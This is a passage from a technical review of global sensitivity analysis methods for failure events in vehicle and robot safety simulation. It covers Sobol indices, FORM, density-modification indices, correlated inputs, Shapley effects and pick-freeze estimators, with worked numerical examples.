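where X_~i means all inputs except X_i. With four inputs, this requires a three-dimensional density, and that was already too much in a test on a short structural column. There the total indices varied by 7 to 19 per cent, with some notable outliers, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the conventional estimators. In another test, on the foundation of an offshore wind turbine, 82 of the inputs described variation in the soil. Ehre and colleagues left those out of the ranking, partly because earlier studies had found their effect negligible, and noted that an 82-dimensional density estimate would have been technically impossible anyway. They recommend the method for first-order indices with any number of inputs, but for total indices only when there are few.

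This limit is a problem for vehicle safety. When several conditions must coincide to cause an unsafe event, engineers need the total indices. But a starting state with position, heading and speed for two vehicles has eight components, so each total index would need a seven-dimensional density.

Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, try to go further with better density estimates. They extend the formula to any group of inputs u and rewrite the variance as an average over failed runs only:

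S_u = p/(1 − p) · (average of f_u|F / f_u over failed runs − 1)

This S_u includes interactions within the group, so the total index of X_i is 1 minus the index for the group of all the other inputs. Their own goal is to estimate the Shapley effect, which divides each interaction among its inputs so that the effects add up to 1 even when inputs are correlated. They fit the density to some of the failed runs and compute the average from the rest, since using the same runs for both could bias the result.

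The first test used a linear model with 30 correlated inputs and p of about 0.001. The group indices stabilized after roughly 5,000 to 6,000 failed runs. A mixture of five multivariate Gaussians gave the most accurate Shapley effects overall and took about an hour and a half. Kernel estimates had very wide confidence intervals. Normalizing flows, which are neural networks that learn a density, took 26 hours and estimated the largest effects poorly.

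Results were less encouraging for a forest fire model with ten inputs. With 5,400 failed runs, all three density estimators gave similar answers that missed the reference values, so agreement between estimators is weak evidence that they are right. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that the estimators may share an error because the input distributions are complex, or that the random orderings of inputs used in the calculation were unsuitable. Their error bounds measure random variation around the average estimate and leave out any bias in the density.

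### Replacing the failure boundary with a plane

Structural engineers often avoid sampling by using the first-order reliability method, or FORM. It converts the inputs into independent standard normal variables, then searches for the failure point closest to the origin, called the design point. It replaces the boundary of the unsafe set with a plane through that point. If the design point lies at distance β from the origin, the estimated failure probability is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds β. The direction from the origin to the design point gives each input an importance factor α_i², and these factors add up to 1.

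Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, compare these factors with Sobol indices. Their simplest test has the margin 16 − X1 + 6·X2 − 4·X3, four standard normal inputs, of which X4 has no effect, and p of about 0.014:

| Measure | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORM importance factor | 0.018 | 0.679 | 0.302 | 0 |
| First-order index of the event | 0.002 | 0.258 | 0.054 | 0.000 |
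| Total index of the event | 0.198 | 0.940 | 0.726 | 0 |

Because this margin is linear, the FORM factors are also its Sobol indices. The index for X2 is 36/53. These factors took 39 runs to compute, compared with 600,000 for the event's indices, and they rank the inputs correctly. But they do not measure interactions between inputs, which account for more than two thirds of the event's variance.

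Papaioannou and Straub (2024), in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*, recover the event's indices from the FORM results without further runs. For a single failure mode, their formula reduces to

S_i = (P(U > β and V > β) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

where U and V are standard normal variables with correlation α_i². They stand for two runs that share the same X_i and differ in everything else. For the total index, the correlation is 1 − α_i² and the result is subtracted from 1.

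With a linear boundary, first-order indices fall and total indices rise as failure becomes rarer. For example, the two starting errors of the crop-row robot that rolls 0.44 m without steering had first-order indices of 1/4 each for the squared distance from the centreline. If the output is instead whether the distance exceeds 0.228 m, the failure probability p is 3.4 per cent, each first-order index is 0.13 and each total index is 0.87. Moving the stems out to 0.32 m reduces p to 0.27 per cent, lowers each first-order index to 0.06 and raises each total index to 0.94.

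The full version of the formula handles several failure modes, using a separate plane for each. Papaioannou and Straub tested it on a steel frame that can collapse in four ways. Random sampling with 100 million base samples gave the load a first-order index of 0.558, and the formula gave 0.557. The largest relative error was in a negligible index, for which the formula gave 0.0009 instead of 0.0002. For a loaded beam propped by a bar, with some inputs far from normally distributed, the formula gave one total index as 0.364 instead of 0.426.

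FORM fails when a few planes cannot represent the unsafe set, or when the search misses part of it. Lemaître and colleagues show this with the Ishigami function, a standard test function with strong interactions, counting outputs below a threshold as failures. The unsafe set has six separate parts and p is about 0.006, but FORM estimated p at 0.54 and attributed all the importance to one input. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, object that FORM's geometry implies that each input pushes the outcome in only one direction. This is not true of a robot driving between two rows of crops, which can leave the safe region on either side. Two planes would be enough for the robot, but a controller that switches modes, or a neural network that misreads certain images, may have scattered unsafe regions whose locations nobody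 knows in advance.

### Changing the input distribution

Lemaître and colleagues instead propose measuring how p changes when the distribution of one input changes. They shift the mean or variance of X_i while changing its density as little as possible. To find the new failure probability p′, they weight each failed run by the ratio of the new density to the old at its X_i, then divide the sum of the weights by the total number of runs. Their density-modification index is p′/p − 1 if the probability rises and 1 − p/p′ if it falls, so +1 means the failure probability has doubled and −1 means it has halved.

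In the earlier example with speed and heading, doubling the chance of a top-tenth speed doubles p, which gives an index of +1. The first-order Sobol index of 0.09 does not show how strongly p depends on that chance.

On the thresholded Ishigami function, the three inputs have first-order indices of only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.07 for the failure event, and total indices of 0.82, 0.68 and 0.93. Lemaître and colleagues conclude that Sobol indices barely distinguish between the inputs here. Density modification is more useful to an engineer deciding what to do. Moving the mean of the third input close to either end of its range makes failure roughly eleven times as likely, while raising the mean of the first almost eliminates it. All these results came from the same 100,000 runs.

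In a flood model with a failure probability of about 0.0009, the FORM importance factors were 73 per cent for riverbed friction and 25 per cent for flow rate. The first-order Sobol indices were 24 per cent and 1 per cent. Shifting the mean of either input by up to one standard deviation changed the failure probability by a similar amount, so an engineer who relied on the first-order indices would have wrongly dismissed the flow rate.

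The method needs comparable shifts for different inputs, which may not exist. The distribution of a normally distributed speed can shift by one unit without changing shape, but a uniformly distributed position cannot move past its limits, so shifting its mean concentrates the density towards one end. Relative shifts don't solve this problem, because a 10 per cent shift moves a mean of 1 by 0.1 and a mean of 10,000 by 1,000. The effects of small shifts can also be indistinguishable from sampling error. For the second Ishigami input, the confidence interval included zero for all shifts of the mean up to about 1.5 in either direction.

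Raguet and Marrel find such shifts somewhat artificial when the true input distributions are unknown, but accept them for studying errors in a distribution's estimated parameters. Initial states often call for that kind of study, because an engineer has to estimate the spread of starting headings from limited data and would like to know how much an error in that estimate matters.

### Whether a run fails, and how badly

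Raguet and Marrel distinguish two kinds of sensitivity analysis for failures. Target sensitivity analysis is used to find which inputs, over their whole range, determine whether failure occurs. Conditional sensitivity analysis covers only the cases that fail and is used to find what determines the outcome among them, such as the depth of a collision. Sobol indices of the indicator are a form of target sensitivity analysis.

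The input that determines whether failure occurs can differ from the one that most affects the output once it has occurred. Derennes, Morio and Simatos (2019), in *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures*, use an output that equals X1 when X1 is at most 3 and X1 + |X2| when X1 exceeds 3. Failure means an output above 3. X1 alone determines whether that happens, so the event's Sobol indices are 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. Once failure has occurred, X2, which is more widely spread than X1, largely determines how far the output exceeds 3.

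Sobol indices are a poor fit for the conditional question, because inputs that are independent overall can become correlated among failures. If the unsteered robot hits the crops despite a small heading error, it must have started far off-centre. Derennes and colleagues therefore measure dependence without variance. Their target measure is half the area between the density of X_i among failures and its overall density. It ranges from 0, if the two are identical, to 1, if they do not overlap. Their conditional measure similarly compares the joint distribution of X_i and the output among failures with what it would be if the two were independent. In the toy model, the target measure is 0.999 for X1 and 0 for X2, while the conditional measure is 0.08 for X1 and 0.77 for X2.

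The target measure can detect joint causes that first-order indices miss. In the speed and heading example, each input scores 0.9. Derennes and colleagues found the same pattern in a mass held by two springs. This system fails if a pulse of force moves the mass too far, which happens with a probability of about 0.00009. None of the six inputs had an estimated first-order index above 0.02, but on the target measure the force scored 0.91 and the stiffness of the main spring scored 0.83.

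However, the measure is computed for one input at a time and can completely miss joint causes. Suppose two robots start at random points on a circular track and collide only if they start very close together. Collisions are equally common all round the track, so each robot's starting position has the same density among failures as among all runs. Each robot's target measure and first-order index are therefore zero, and its total index is 1.

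Small values of these measures can also be overestimated. In one test, the true conditional score of an input was 0.001, but the average estimate was 0.07 because the method that generated the failures did not make them independent enough. Taking ten times as many steps in the method's last stage lowered the estimate to 0.02.

The most relevant test for initial states concerns the first stage of a space launcher, which falls into the ocean after separation. The inputs are errors in altitude, velocity, flight-path angle, azimuth (compass direction) and leftover propellant at separation, plus an error in drag. The output is the distance between the planned and actual points of impact. Failure means that this distance exceeds a set limit, which has a probability of 0.00014. Azimuth had the most influence on the distance over all runs, but it came last of the six inputs on both the target measure,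 at 0.07, and the conditional measure. Velocity came first on both, with a target score of 0.82, followed by flight-path angle with 0.58. A team that had ranked the separation errors by their effect on the distance over all runs would therefore have worked on azimuth instead of velocity. Derennes and colleagues needed about 194,000 runs for this analysis.

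## Choosing the range of initial states, and what to do when they are correlated

Before computing any index, an engineer has to decide how much each starting variable varies, and this choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose the crop-row robot rolls one metre without steering, and its starting heading has a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Heading then accounts for 84 per cent of the variance in the robot's final distance from the centreline. If a docking rail halves that standard deviation, heading's contribution to the variance falls to a quarter, from 0.0305 to 0.0076. The contribution of starting distance stays at 0.0058, so heading's share drops to 57 per cent.

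| Standard deviation of heading | Heading's share | Distance's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5° | 25% | 75% |
| 5° | 57% | 43% |
| 10° | 84% | 16% |
| 20° | 95% | 5% |

The robot is the same in every row. For a linear output Y = a·X1 + b·X2 with independent inputs, the ratio of the two indices is

S1/S2 = a²σ1² / (b²σ2²)

where σ1 and σ2 are the standard deviations. Doubling one of them quadruples the ratio.

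Widening an input's range usually raises its share of the output variance, but not always. Cousin, Janon and colleagues (2014), in *On the consistency of Sobol indices with respect to stochastic ordering*, look for conditions on the function under which the indices behave consistently as an input becomes more dispersed. They also warn that the order of the indices depends heavily on the input distributions. If the function has a threshold, widening the range can lower the share. Suppose a car's automatic braking works only above 20 km/h, and speed affects the output only by switching the braking on, which adds one unit. With speeds uniform between 10 and 30 km/h, half the runs trigger the braking and speed contributes a variance of 0.25. If the range extends to 90 km/h, seven eighths of the runs trigger it and the variance falls to 0.11. If a second, independent input adds 0.25 in both cases,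 speed's share falls from 50 to 30 per cent.

### Where the distribution comes from

Measured operating data are the natural choice if the indices are meant to describe real traffic. Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models*, fitted distributions to about 18 million records from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars. The records cover two scenarios in which the car ahead brakes, both based on UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping systems. The starting variables include the car's speed and its distance or time gap to the car ahead.

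Even a data set this large has a selection effect, because the cars send a record only when their assistance systems detect a critical situation and the customer has given consent. The fitted distribution therefore describes near-emergencies rather than ordinary driving. Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that only critical scenarios matter for validation. That is reasonable for estimating risk, but Sobol indices based on these records would explain only the variance within critical situations, and the initial conditions could rank differently across all trips.

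An engineering tolerance gives the limits of an initial state but not its distribution between them. Joshi and colleagues use normal distributions with the robot's safety limits at three standard deviations. A uniform distribution between the same limits has three times the variance. If an engineer uses a uniform distribution for heading and keeps the normal one for distance, heading's share of the output variance after one metre rises from 84 to 94 per cent. If distance is uniform and heading is normal, heading's share falls to 64 per cent.

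Sampling uniformly over a range chosen for testing covers extreme initial states as densely as ordinary ones, which helps in a search for failures. However, the indices then depend on the ranges chosen for the test, and a variable can rank first merely because its range was set wide.

### Checking how far the indices move

An engineer who doubts the distribution can repeat the analysis with others, but has to think of them first and may need new runs. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, instead search for the most damaging small change using only the existing runs. They treat the total index as a function of the input density and compute its derivative with respect to that density. The calculation has four steps:

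1. A regression tree, which splits the data to predict the output, divides the input space into boxes with at least 50 samples each.
2. The derivative shows, for each box, whether more probability there would raise or lower the index.
3. The method raises or lowers the density in every box accordingly, which gives the locally worst change.
4. It weights each existing run by the ratio of the new density to the old and recomputes the indices.

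The change in density can grow until the relative sampling error of any one index reaches 1.5 times its original value. For a test function with ten uniform inputs, this limit allowed changes of up to 33 per cent.

The size of the indices and their ranking need separate checks, as a linear example shows. For the output 1.5·X1 + 1.25·X2 + X3 with independent uniform inputs, the indices are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. The perturbation with the largest absolute effect lowered all three indices but left the inputs' relative importance unchanged. Another perturbation lowered the first index and raised the other two.

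Their most relevant example for initial states is the Lorenz system, a three-equation model of atmospheric convection. The uncertain inputs are its three parameters and three initial conditions, and the output is a ratio of two state variables after one time unit. Two of the parameters had the most influence, but the size of their indices and their relative importance were uncertain. The indices of the first two initial conditions were robust. The third had little influence under any perturbation, so an analyst could safely fix it.

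Hart and Gremaud then gave that third initial condition a skewed distribution, which made all the indices look more robust than they were. The regression tree had never split on that variable, so every box included a region of very low density, which limited the changes the method could make. Splitting the boxes along that variable as well revealed larger changes in the indices.

The second method, in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018), changes each input's own distribution and keeps the inputs independent. It divides only one range at a time, so the divisions can be finer. On a linear function with ten inputs, it produced larger changes in the indices than the first method. The first method also introduces correlations, which tend to shrink total indices. Hart and Gremaud recommend the first method when an analyst has assumed independence for lack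 of better knowledge, and the second when independence is credible.

They tested the second method on a model of a spreading contaminant with nine inputs, each uniform within 30 per cent of its nominal value. Source strength ranked first but fell to fifth under the least favourable perturbation, while three other inputs stayed negligible throughout. The ranking may therefore be more reliable for identifying unimportant inputs than for identifying the most important one.

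Neither method can extend a range beyond the values the original runs covered, and both find only the locally worst change. The first also works poorly when the distribution is far from uniform. This is a problem for vehicles, because a normal distribution of starting errors has few samples in its tails, where failures tend to occur. When the range is uncertain, Hart and Gremaud suggest treating its endpoints as random, which produces a wider distribution that the second method can perturb.

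### Why starting variables are correlated

Drivers and cruise controllers leave a larger gap at higher speed, so speed and following distance rise together. An engineer could use headway time instead of distance, which would remove the correlation if the range of headway times were the same at all speeds. But in the data of Reichenbächer and colleagues, headway time tends to fall as speed rises.

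Motion also creates correlation. If the robot's starting distance and heading are independent and it rolls at 1 m/s without steering, the correlation between its distance and heading rises to 0.22 after 0.1 s and 0.92 after 1 s, because robots that point left move left.

Steering reverses the sign of the correlation between the robot's current distance and heading. With the controller described earlier, the correlation is about −0.03 after 0.1 s, −0.87 after 0.5 s and −0.99 after 1 s. By then, a robot to the right of the centreline is almost certain to point left, because the controller has turned it that way.

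Correlation between state variables matters for any analysis that starts partway through a run. Joshi and colleagues compute sensitivity to the vehicle's state at a previous time step. If that step isn't the first, independent distributions for distance and heading include many states that the controller would rarely produce.

### What correlation does to the indices

Suppose a car's safety margin rises with its gap to the car ahead and falls equally with its speed. In standardised units, the margin is X1 − X2, where both inputs are normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ. The function has no interaction. Each first-order index is (1 − ρ)/2 and each total index is (1 + ρ)/2:

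| Correlation | First-order index of each | Sum of first-order indices | Total index of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

At a correlation of 0.5, an analyst who applied the usual rules would attribute half the variance to an interaction that doesn't exist. At −0.5, the first-order indices add up to 150 per cent and each exceeds the corresponding total index. The decomposition behind the indices assumes that the inputs are independent. Ehre and colleagues explain that the function can still be split into pieces when the inputs are dependent, but the split is no longer unique and the variance also includes covariances between the pieces.

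When speed and gap are correlated, the first-order index of speed also includes the part of the gap's effect that can be predicted from speed. The total index of speed equals the relative squared error of the best approximation that doesn't use speed, so it is still a sound guide to whether a model can omit that variable. But neither index measures the effect of changing the speed while leaving the distribution of gaps alone.

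### Grouping, conditional sampling and transformation

The simplest remedy is to treat correlated variables as one input. Speed and gap could form one group and the car's lateral offset another, if the offset is independent of both. The group indices and their interaction then add up to 1 again. Grouping needs fewer indices than a full analysis, but it can't show whether speed or gap matters more. For the steered robot after one second, all the state variables would be in one group.

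Another option is to keep the ordinary indices and use an estimator that accounts for the correlation, such as the one Kucherenko, Tarantola and Annoni published in 2012. For the total index of speed, it compares pairs of runs that have the same gap but different speeds. The second speed is drawn from those that occur at that gap, so the analyst needs the conditional distributions. In a test by Ehre and colleagues with four inputs, this took 3 million runs. The indices still mix the effects of the vehicle with those of the correlation.

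A third approach transforms the inputs into independent ones. The Rosenblatt transformation keeps the first variable and replaces each later one with the part that the earlier variables don't predict. The results depend on the order of the variables. In the car example with a correlation of 0.5, putting gap first gives it 25 per cent of the variance and leaves 75 per cent for the remaining part of speed. If speed goes first, it gets 25 per cent and the remaining part of gap gets 75 per cent. Both divisions add up to 100 per cent, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. The number of possible orders also grows quickly with the number of variables, reaching 40,320 for eight state variables.

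Ehre and colleagues build on a method proposed by Mara and Tarantola that needs only as many orders as there are inputs. Each input comes first in one order, which gives its full index, and last in another, which gives its independent index. For the foundation of an offshore wind turbine, the wind load had a full first-order index of about 0.75 for the failure event but an independent index of 0.25. Most of its influence therefore came from its dependence on two uncertain parameters that determine the load's distribution. Those parameters had independent indices of zero because they affect the foundation only through the load.

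The conventional way to estimate all these indices takes n·d(d + 2)/2 runs for d inputs and n samples per analysis. With eight inputs, that is 40n runs, compared with 5n for Kucherenko and colleagues' estimator. Ehre and colleagues avoid the extra runs by applying the failure-sample formula to each transformed set of inputs.

The transformation also needs a model of the correlation. The transformation is easy to compute under the Nataf model, which uses only each variable's own distribution and the correlations between pairs. The Nataf model is equivalent to a Gaussian copula, one of the three models that Reichenbächer and colleagues fitted to their driving data. The copula had the worst log-likelihood in both scenarios. In one scenario, its samples were also about seven times as far from the real data as the other two models' samples, but in the other scenario they were slightly closer than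 one of the other models' samples. The copula took less than a minute to fit, while the others took between 5 and 28 minutes. An engineer who chooses it for convenience may therefore get indices that are precise but describe traffic that differs from real traffic.

### Shapley effects

Shapley effects avoid choosing an order by averaging over all of them. In the car example, gap gets 25 per cent of the variance in one order and 75 per cent in the other, so its Shapley effect is 50 per cent. The idea comes from a 1953 rule by Lloyd Shapley for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players, and Art Owen proposed it for variance in 2014. For d inputs, the formula is

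Sh_i = sum over all groups u without i of [|u|!·(d − |u| − 1)!/d!]·[c(u and i) − c(u)]

Here |u| is the number of inputs in the group u, and c(u) = Var(E[Y | X_u])/Var(Y) is the share of variance that the group explains. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of u come before i.

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, work out the case of two normal inputs. For Y = β1·X1 + β2·X2 with correlation ρ,

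Var(Y)·Sh_1 = β1²σ1²·(1 − ρ²/2) + ρ·β1β2·σ1σ2 + β2²σ2²·ρ²/2

Suppose the unsteered robot's starting distance and heading have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because a worn docking rail pushes it to one side and turns it the same way. After one metre, the three measures are:

| Measure | Distance | Heading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 54% | 91% | 145% |
| Total index | 9% | 46% | 55% |
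| Shapley effect | 31% | 69% | 100% |

Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) gives this as their advantage over Sobol indices when inputs are dependent. With independent inputs, each interaction is divided equally among the inputs involved, so an input's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices. With correlated inputs, it can fall outside that range. Iooss and Prieur use the example Y = X1 + X2·X3, where X1 and X3 are correlated. If all three inputs have variance 1 and the correlation is 0.7, X3 has a Shapley effect of 0.29, which is above both its first-order index of 0.245 and its total index of 0.255.

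A Shapley effect close to zero means that the input contributes little through either interaction or correlation. A large one is harder to interpret. According to *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (2026), Shapley effects combine the contributions of the model and of the dependence between inputs.

As a result, an input with no causal role can receive a positive share. If Y = X1 and X2 is correlated with X1, the formula gives X2 a Shapley effect of ρ²/2. Suppose a car's stopping distance depends only on its speed, and engine temperature has a correlation of 0.9 with speed. The formula then attributes 40 per cent of the variance to temperature, though cooling the engine wouldn't shorten the stop. Temperature's total index is zero, so reporting it alongside the Shapley effect would expose the problem.

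Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, consider it a serious flaw that an input with almost no direct influence on the output can get a substantial Shapley effect through correlation. In their example, Y = X1 + X2 + 0.001·X3, and X3 has a Shapley effect of 0.2028 because its correlation with X1 is 0.9. Redundant inputs also split the importance between them. When all p inputs are perfectly correlated, each gets 1/p, so an analyst can make speed look less important by including several measurements of it as separate inputs.

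Giving engine temperature some credit makes sense when choosing what to monitor, but is misleading when choosing what to control. Temperature would help to predict the stopping distance if no speed reading were available.

The amount of computation is a further objection, because the number of groups doubles with each added input, reaching 256 for eight. Analysts can instead average over a random sample of orders. Monteiro and colleagues reuse each group's index for the next input in the order, so each order needs only d − 1 indices. Even so, Iooss and Prieur used about 730,000 runs for a standard test function with only three inputs. A surrogate fitted to 200 runs later gave satisfactory estimates for the same function.

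Proportional marginal effects, which Herin and colleagues proposed in 2024, also add up to 1 but give more weight to some orderings of the inputs than to others. An input gets zero if it adds nothing once the other inputs are known, provided that the correlation isn't perfect. In Cho and Joseph's example, the share of X3 falls from 0.2028 to 0.0000005. The exact calculation also covers every group of inputs, so Cho and Joseph first screen out inactive inputs. If five of twenty inputs remain, the number of groups falls from about a million to 32.

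When two variables are perfectly correlated, engineers can't tell from operating data which of them affects the outcome. They can often find out with a simulator by changing engine temperature, for example, while keeping speed fixed, even if the resulting combinations never occur on the road.

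## Computing the indices from simulation runs

The first-order index of an input is defined using the variance of an average. To estimate it directly for a robot's heading, an engineer would fix the heading, average the outcome over many simulator runs with different values of the other inputs, and repeat this for many headings. With 1,000 headings and 1,000 runs at each, this takes a million runs for one input. The pick-freeze method needs only two runs per heading, but it assumes that the inputs are independent.

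### Why two runs are enough

Run the simulator from a random starting state and call the outcome Y. Then run it again with the same heading but with everything else drawn afresh, and call the new outcome Y′. If heading largely determines the outcome, Y and Y′ will be close. If the average outcome is the same at every heading, they will be uncorrelated. Their covariance is exactly the numerator of the first-order index:

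Cov(Y, Y′) = Var(E[Y | X_i])

The covariance of Y and Y′ equals the variance of E[Y | X_i]. When X_i is fixed, the two runs are independent and have the same distribution, so the product Y·Y′ averages E[Y | X_i]². Averaging over all values of X_i shows that Y·Y′ and E[Y | X_i]² have the same mean. Subtracting the squared overall mean of Y from both gives the covariance and the variance. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2020), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, write out this proof for a yes-or-no output, but it holds for any output with finite variance. The same pairs of runs can therefore be used for both the safety margin and the unsafe event.

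The result holds for the invented table from the start. A robot that starts straight has a clearance of 10 or 8 cm, and one that starts at an angle has 4 or −6 cm. The product of the clearances from two independent runs with the same heading averages 9² = 81 for straight starts and (−1)² = 1 for angled ones, which gives 41 overall. Subtracting the square of the overall mean clearance, 4² = 16, leaves 25, the same contribution from heading as before.

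The outputs Y and Y′ of two runs that share only X_i also have the same variance, so their correlation is the first-order index of X_i. *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2021) includes the ordinary sample correlation among its estimators for this reason.

For the total index, the engineer does the opposite and redraws only X_i. If Y″ is the new outcome, then

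E[(Y − Y″)²] / 2 = ST_i · Var(Y)

The left side equals Var(Y) − Cov(Y, Y″), and this covariance is the variance explained by all the other inputs together.

### Two matrices and a column swap

A standard design arranges the runs so that each one is used several times:

1. Draw N random starting states and write them as the rows of a matrix A, with one column for each of the d inputs.
2. Draw another N independent starting states and call this matrix B.
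3. For each input i, copy A and replace column i with column i of B. Call the result AB_i.
4. Run the simulator once from every row of every matrix.
5. Compare the outputs row by row. B and AB_i share only X_i, so they give its first-order index. A and AB_i differ only in X_i, so they give its total index.

Computing all the first-order and total indices takes N(d + 2) runs, one for each row of the d + 2 matrices, which have N rows each. With d = 8 starting variables and N = 1,000, that is 10,000 runs. If perception noise counts as an input, the simulator's random seed adds one more column to each matrix.

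Second-order indices need another d matrices, each a copy of B with one column from A, for a total of N(2d + 2) runs. For example, the copy of A with B's heading and the copy of B with A's speed have the same heading and speed but differ in every other column. The covariance of their outputs therefore gives the variance that heading and speed explain together, and subtracting the two first-order terms leaves the interaction. R-universe's *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Model Outputs and Importance Measures* lists a 2002 scheme by Saltelli that computes first-order, second-order and total indices.

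The simulator can run separately from the analysis software. The *sobol_indices* function in the Python library SciPy also accepts stored outputs for A, B and the swapped matrices.

### Sixteen runs of the robot

Suppose the robot again rolls one metre without steering. To keep the arithmetic simple, let heading h be the sideways drift it causes over that metre, so that the final distance from the centreline is d + h, with everything in centimetres. With N = 4 and two inputs, the design takes 16 runs:

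| Row | A (d, h) | B (d, h) | Output from A | Output from B | A with B's heading | A with B's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 10 | −6, 15 | 15 | 9 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | −8, 22 | 4, −12 | 14 | −8 | −20 | 26 |
| 3 | 2, −15 | 9, 20 | −13 | 29 | 22 | −6 |
| 4 | −3, −5 | −7, −18 | −8 | −25 | −21 | −12 |

To estimate heading's first-order index, we multiply each output from B by the corresponding output from A with its heading replaced by B's. These products average 375.75. The eight outputs have a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 416.4, so the estimate is (375.75 − 0.75²)/416.4 = 0.90. The same calculation for distance gives −0.05.

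To estimate heading's total index, we compare the outputs from A with the outputs from A when its heading values are replaced with B's. Half the mean squared difference is 321.9. Dividing this by 280.5, the variance of the eight outputs from A and B, gives an estimate of 1.15. The estimate for distance is 0.15.

The exact first-order indices are 0.84 for heading and 0.16 for distance, and the total indices are the same because the inputs don't interact. Four rows are enough to rank the inputs correctly here, but two of the four estimates are impossible, one below 0 and the other above 1. The number of rows needed for a reliable answer depends on the system.

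### Which formula to use

Statisticians have proposed several ways to turn these outputs into an index. In the table, a, b and c are the outputs from the same row of A, B and AB_i, avg is the average over rows, V is the estimated variance of the output, and m is the mean of all the b and c values together.

| Estimator | Formula | Where it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol', original | S_i = (avg(b·c) − avg(b)²) / V | Large indices, with the mean already subtracted |
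| Saltelli | S_i = avg(b·(c − a)) / V | Better than the original for small indices |
| Janon–Monod | S_i = (avg(b·c) − m²) / (avg((b² + c²)/2) − m²) | Indices above about 0.4 |
| Owen | S_i = avg((b − z)·(c − a)) / V | Indices below about 0.1 |
| Jansen | ST_i = avg((a − c)²) / (2V) | Total indices |

The Janon–Monod estimator uses both members of each pair to estimate the mean and variance. Janon, Klein and colleagues (2013), in *Asymptotic normality and efficiency of two Sobol index estimators*, proved that in large samples this estimator is never less accurate than one that uses b alone for the variance, and that no other well-behaved estimator based on the same pairs has a smaller large-sample variance.

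Owen's estimator can still do better on small indices because it uses more runs than those pairs. Its z is the output of a run that starts from the row of B with X_i drawn a third time, which raises the total to N(2d + 2) runs. If X_i hardly matters, b is close to z and c is close to a, so the formula averages products of two small numbers and has little noise. Owen (2012), in *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices*, tested it on a product of six factors. After allowing for the extra runs, it was about 5.5 times as efficient as Saltelli's formula for an index of 0.01, but only about three quarters as efficient for an index of 0.165.

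The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.1 come from *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), which compared estimators on two standard test functions and a rainfall model. An engineer seldom knows beforehand how large an index is. Owen's formula has to be planned for before the runs, but the other first-order formulas all use the same three sets of outputs, so the engineer can choose between them afterwards.

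Jansen's formula averages squares, so it can't be negative, and it gives exactly zero for an input that has no effect. This makes it convenient for deciding which starting variables to drop. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) found that Jansen's formula, the total-index version of Janon–Monod and a newer formula by Azzini and Rosati were consistently robust. An earlier comparison by Becker had ranked Jansen above Janon–Monod, but the 2020 tests found no significant difference between them.

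### Why the mean should be subtracted first

Adding a constant to every output leaves the true indices unchanged, because variance doesn't depend on the mean. The estimates can still change a great deal. If an engineer adds k to every output, the numerator of Sobol's original formula changes by

k · (avg(c) − avg(b))

The two averages have the same expected value but differ slightly in any finite sample, and a large k magnifies the difference.

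Owen describes a test by Sobol' and Myshetskaya in which the output had a mean of 27 and the weakest of three inputs contributed a variance of 0.0675. With 256,000 samples, the two averages typically differ by about 0.0032. Multiplying this difference by the mean gives an error of about 0.09, which is larger than the variance being estimated. The original formula returned 2.239 times the true value, while the other formulas in the test returned between 0.975 and 1.104 times the true value.

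Saltelli's formula has a similar error term, k · (avg(c) − avg(a)). But runs from A and AB_i differ only in X_i, so their averages nearly coincide when X_i is unimportant, which is why this formula does better than the original on small indices. Centring still improves it. On the same function, Owen found that subtracting the true mean from both outputs was 74 times as efficient as Saltelli's formula for the weakest input, and Owen's own estimator was about 4,300 times as efficient.

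For an unsafe event, the estimation error depends on which outcome is coded as 1. Suppose the system fails when speed and heading are both in their top 10 per cent, which gives each a first-order index of 0.09. With 1,000 pairs, the original formula has a typical error of about 0.1 if failed runs count as 1 and safe runs as 0. Reversing the coding raises the mean from 0.01 to 0.99 and the typical error to about 0.4.

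The Janon–Monod formula gives the same answer, apart from rounding, whatever constant the engineer adds to every output. Janon and colleagues recommend subtracting the mean before multiplying to reduce rounding errors, which can matter if a car's position is measured from a distant map origin. The mean should come from only the two output columns used for that index. Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical inference for Sobol pick freeze Monte Carlo method*, tried computing it from every available output and found that the estimates varied more.

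### Spreading the starting states more evenly

Random starting states leave gaps in some places and cluster in others. Quasi-random sampling replaces them with a fixed list of points that fills the space more evenly. The best-known list is the Sobol' sequence. Ilya Sobol' devised both this sequence, which gives the starting states to simulate, and the Sobol index, which is calculated from the results. Engineers can use either without the other.

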